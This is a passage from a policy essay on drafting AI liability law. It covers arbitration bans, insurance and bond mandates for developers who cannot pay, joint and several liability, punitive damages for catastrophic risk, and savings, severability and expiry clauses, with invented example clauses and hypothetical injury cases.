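Congress can override the Federal Arbitration Act, as it did in 2022 for disputes over sexual assault and harassment, but it must do so clearly. Although a federal statute on credit repair companies described consumers as having a "right to sue" and voided any waiver of their rights, the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause in *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012).

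The AI LEAD Act might have the same problem. It forbids contract terms that rule out "any forum or procedure" but never uses the word "arbitration", and neither does the passage on such terms in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. A court might well find the ban clear enough, since an arbitration clause rules out going to court. It would be safer to write, "No agreement made before an injury may require arbitration of a claim under this act." Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and this wording would still let people choose it once they know what their claim is about.

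### When the developer cannot pay

A developer's limited assets work like a cap on damages. Take the $20 million safeguard that cuts the chance of a $3 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, and suppose the developer is strictly liable but worth only $500 million. After a disaster, victims would get about 17 cents for each dollar they lost.

The table shows what insurance would change if the insurer paid first, the developer then paid whatever it could, and the premium equaled the insurer's expected payout, with no allowance for overhead or profit. In the last row, the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has the safeguard and charges $50 million either way.

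| Required insurance | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | Expected cost with the safeguard | Worth buying? | Victims get after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $20 million + $5 million = $25 million | No | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million + $10 million = $30 million | $20 million + $10 million + $5 million = $35 million | No | $1.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $50 million + $10 million = $60 million | $20 million + $25 million + $5 million = $50 million | Yes | $3 billion |
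| $2.5 billion, at a fixed premium | $50 million + $10 million = $60 million | $20 million + $50 million + $5 million = $75 million | No | $3 billion |

Requiring a small amount of insurance would triple what victims get but wouldn't persuade the developer to buy the safeguard. Persuading it would take at least $1.5 billion of coverage from an insurer that checks for the safeguard. If the insurer doesn't check, the safeguard still saves the developer only $5 million, so the developer has no more reason to buy it than it had without insurance.

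The largest technology companies could survive losses of this size. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the roughly $20 billion that he considers the most any company can buy in commercial insurance. But a bankrupt AI startup might have little left to sell, because much of its value lies in algorithms, brands and skilled staff, and California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from leaving for a competitor. The damage from a disaster such as an engineered pandemic could exceed any developer's assets and insurance combined.

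### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurers can inspect customers, charge careful ones less, or refuse coverage until a customer fixes a problem. They sometimes pay for safety research. But Trout also collects examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by checking boxes and hiding information. Research on other industries therefore supports only the claim that insurance sometimes reduces harm, despite the moral hazard it creates.

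Trout predicts an insurance mandate would help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Customers punish a company whose product fails them, but market pressure does much less to protect strangers. He also thinks overconfident founders and a race for market share lead developers to neglect these risks. He expects much less benefit for ordinary product accidents, which would include most chatbot injuries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could gain from a mandate, though it did not fund his article.

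He recommends requiring insurance only for a few major developers and only for catastrophes. A broad mandate with low limits would mostly cover small accidents that existing policies already pay for. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer owns, because the risk would stay with the company.

That existing coverage may be shrinking. Most business policies do not mention AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, but by late 2025 more insurers were adding AI exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. For catastrophes, Trout considers it "all but guaranteed" that current policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

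A law that requires only "$1 billion of liability insurance" could be useless, because a developer might buy a policy that excludes the disaster the legislature had in mind. The law should list the harms that the policy must cover. If no insurer will sell such a policy, though, the developer could not legally release its model. Legislators can avoid that by accepting other guarantees, such as a bond, a bank's letter of credit or money in a trust.

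There is good evidence for guarantees from the oil and gas industry. The economist Judson Boomhower studied a 2001 change in Texas that made producers post bonds against the cost of environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market, mostly small companies with worse environmental records, and pollution fell. Setting the right amount for an AI developer would be harder, because the risks of a frontier model are much less familiar than those of an oil well.

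Legislators should be wary of accepting a company's wealth as a guarantee that it will be able to pay. Several American states let large coal companies promise to clean up their mines without setting money aside, and some of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. The required amount of coverage also needs to rise automatically with inflation. Federal law has required most trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of liability coverage since the 1980s, and that sum has lost most of its value to inflation.

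Any such requirement would be hardest on small developers. The Institute for Law & AI published a response to a similar objection to strict liability, arguing that a system that does more good than harm should be profitable even when its developer pays for the harm. That is too optimistic, because a developer is paid for only part of the good its model does. Scientists who use a cheap model to find a drug, for example, may create far more value than they pay for. But the objection about small developers matters less if the requirement applies only to models that could cause a catastrophe.

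### Making someone else pay, or making the developer pay sooner

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose a developer and a therapy startup are equally to blame for a $10 million loss, and the startup has only $1 million. If each owed only its own share, the victim would get $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim would get all $10 million, including $9 million from the developer. This compensates victims well, but it can make a company pay for another's carelessness.

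The AI LEAD Act muddles the rule of joint and several liability, under which a defendant can owe more than its own portion of the harm. It makes the developer and deployer "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", so a developer would argue that the family could collect only $5 million from it. The drafters should delete "the portion of" and everything after "harm".

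Under the U.S. Senate bill, a deployer may have to pay in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital would then have reason to ask whether the developer of its diagnostic tool could pay for a serious mistake. But the deployer might be a two-person clinic, and its right to recover the money from a bankrupt developer would be nearly worthless.

A wealthy company might also train a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act addresses this by treating a parent company as the developer if it has day-to-day managerial authority over the work. Investors who only supply money are exempt.

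Gabriel Weil proposes that courts use punitive damages to charge a developer for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe after a smaller accident reveals the danger. Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, or $10 million of expected harm, and a one-in-20 chance of a smaller accident caused by the same flaw. If courts would award $200 million in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer also faces an expected cost of $10 million when it decides whether to release the model.

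The proposal would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that would bankrupt them, which ordinary damages cannot do. Its weakness is that the award depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and no court can tell which estimate is right. If the chance is one in 10,000, for example, the award should be $2 billion.

It would also face constitutional problems. If the smaller accident caused a $5 million loss, a $200 million punitive award would be 40 times the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten times compensation or more would be valid. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to create a civil penalty, payable to the state, for exposing the public to a catastrophic risk, though the Constitution's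 ban on excessive fines would still limit the amount. Nobody has tested either version, so the case for both is theoretical.

### Clauses that outlast the law around them

The invented clauses below assume a law whose section 2 requires audits and whose section 3 gives audited developers some protection from suits.

| Purpose | Invented clause | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Savings clause in a state law | "This act does not limit any claim or remedy under a statute or the common law, except as section 3 expressly provides." | A developer argues that the act replaced negligence law |
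| Savings clause in a federal law | "Nothing in this act, and no decision made under it, preempts a state claim for damages, expressly or by implication." | A developer relies on implied preemption, as Honda did |
| Severability | "If a court invalidates section 2, section 3 has no further effect. If a court invalidates section 3, section 2 remains in force." | A developer keeps the protection after the duty has gone |
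| Expiry | "Section 3 does not apply to harm that occurs after December 31, 2030. No other section expires." | Temporary protection becomes permanent |
| Later federal law | "If federal law preempts section 2, both sections are suspended until the preemption ends." | Congress removes the duty and leaves the protection |

The savings clauses name the common law because courts have sometimes read "law" to mean only statutes and regulations. The AI LEAD Act is less precise, superseding state law that "conflicts" with it but preserving state protections that are "stronger". For example, the federal bill usually requires a plaintiff to show a safer alternative to prove careless design. If a state dropped that requirement, a developer would argue that the state rule conflicts with the Act, even though the plaintiff would consider it a stronger protection.

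An ordinary severability clause keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. That can be dangerous in a law that gives developers protection from suits in exchange for taking on duties. If a court held that the audit rule violated the First Amendment, for example, the protection could remain in force without it. OpenAI addresses a similar problem in its own contract by making the whole section on disputes unenforceable if part of its arbitration terms is struck down and the result would allow class actions.

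Severability clauses should also cover particular applications of a law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) warns that applying the AI LEAD Act to past harm raises due process concerns. The bill's severability clause mentions only invalid "provisions", and a single provision applies the act to both past and future harm. With the severability wording in the institute's model bills, a court could strike down the application to past harm and leave the rest.

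The expiry clause depends on the date of the harm, not the date of release, because otherwise a model released a day before the deadline would be protected for as long as anyone used it. Developers must persuade a majority to renew a protection that expires, whereas opponents of a duty that expires only have to wait, as opponents of the ten-year federal ban on assault weapons did until it lapsed in 2004. The record of expiring protections is mixed. Congress improved the terms of nuclear liability at several renewals, but it never let the liability cap end.

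The last clause suspends the law because federal preemption may be temporary, as it would be under the Great American AI Act. SB 3444 would "no longer apply" once there were overlapping federal rules, so Illinois might have had to pass it again after those rules ended. Developers could object that a suspension takes away their protection through no fault of their own, but it would also free them from the duty they had to meet in exchange.

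If Congress validly abolishes a state-law claim, no wording in a state statute can save it. Congress can even end pending suits, as it did for gun makers. A state can reduce this risk by relying on general negligence law, which most recent federal proposals would preserve. A special rule for AI developers, such as the ARCH Act's strict liability, is more vulnerable to preemption.

A legislature cannot stop later legislatures from amending its laws, but voters sometimes can restrict amendments. California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by ballot initiative without returning to the voters, unless the initiative allows it. Passing a liability law by initiative would protect it from quiet changes in committee, but would also make drafting mistakes harder to fix. Companies can also use initiatives to protect themselves. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies won one that classified many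 of their drivers as contractors, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths vote to amend it.

### Checks before and after the vote

A bill's history usually shows which legislator offered an amendment but not who wrote it, so nobody can say where SB 3444's immunity came from. A legislature could require members to publish any text that outsiders supplied for an amendment that changes who can sue or what a defendant owes. The European Parliament already makes its lead negotiators list the outside groups that gave them input on a bill. Companies could still avoid being named by working through a trade group, or avoid the requirement by suggesting an idea without supplying the words.

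In a 2019 investigation, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare bills across the country and found more than 10,000 over eight years that were copied almost entirely from model legislation. Outside drafting is common and often detectable, but there is little evidence that disclosing it produces better laws.

Legislatures could also have independent lawyers test a bill on hypothetical injury cases before the vote. One lawyer would argue for the victim and another for the developer, and the legislature would publish the results.

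| Invented injury | Question for the lawyers |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old is hurt after accepting an arbitration clause and a $100 limit | Can the family reach a jury? |
| A model seriously injures 98 people, and then two more fall ill | Does anyone lose a claim? |
| A startup worth $2 million causes $50 million of damage | Who pays the other $48 million? |
| A developer obeys every rule but hides a danger it knows about | Can it end the case before discovery? |

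Asking the second question would have exposed the problem with SB 3444's threshold. The exercise would take a few weeks of legal work, far less than years of litigation over one ambiguous word. It is untested as a way to improve liability laws, and it would be of little use if the lawyers also worked for developers or for the firms that sue them.

More evidence supports reviewing a law after its first cases. Published figures showed how rarely the pandemic injury fund pays, which nobody could have learned from the statute. The EU's new Product Liability Directive requires the European Commission to review it by December 2030 and member states to publish their appeal courts' final judgments under it.

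American legislators would have less to review, because many cases end in arbitration or, like Garcia's, in confidential settlements. California already requires arbitration companies to publish data on consumer cases, including who won and how much they got. An AI liability law could require developers to report similar figures for every injury claim, without naming victims. If the review came a year before a protection expired, developers that wanted to keep the protection would have to defend it with those figures.
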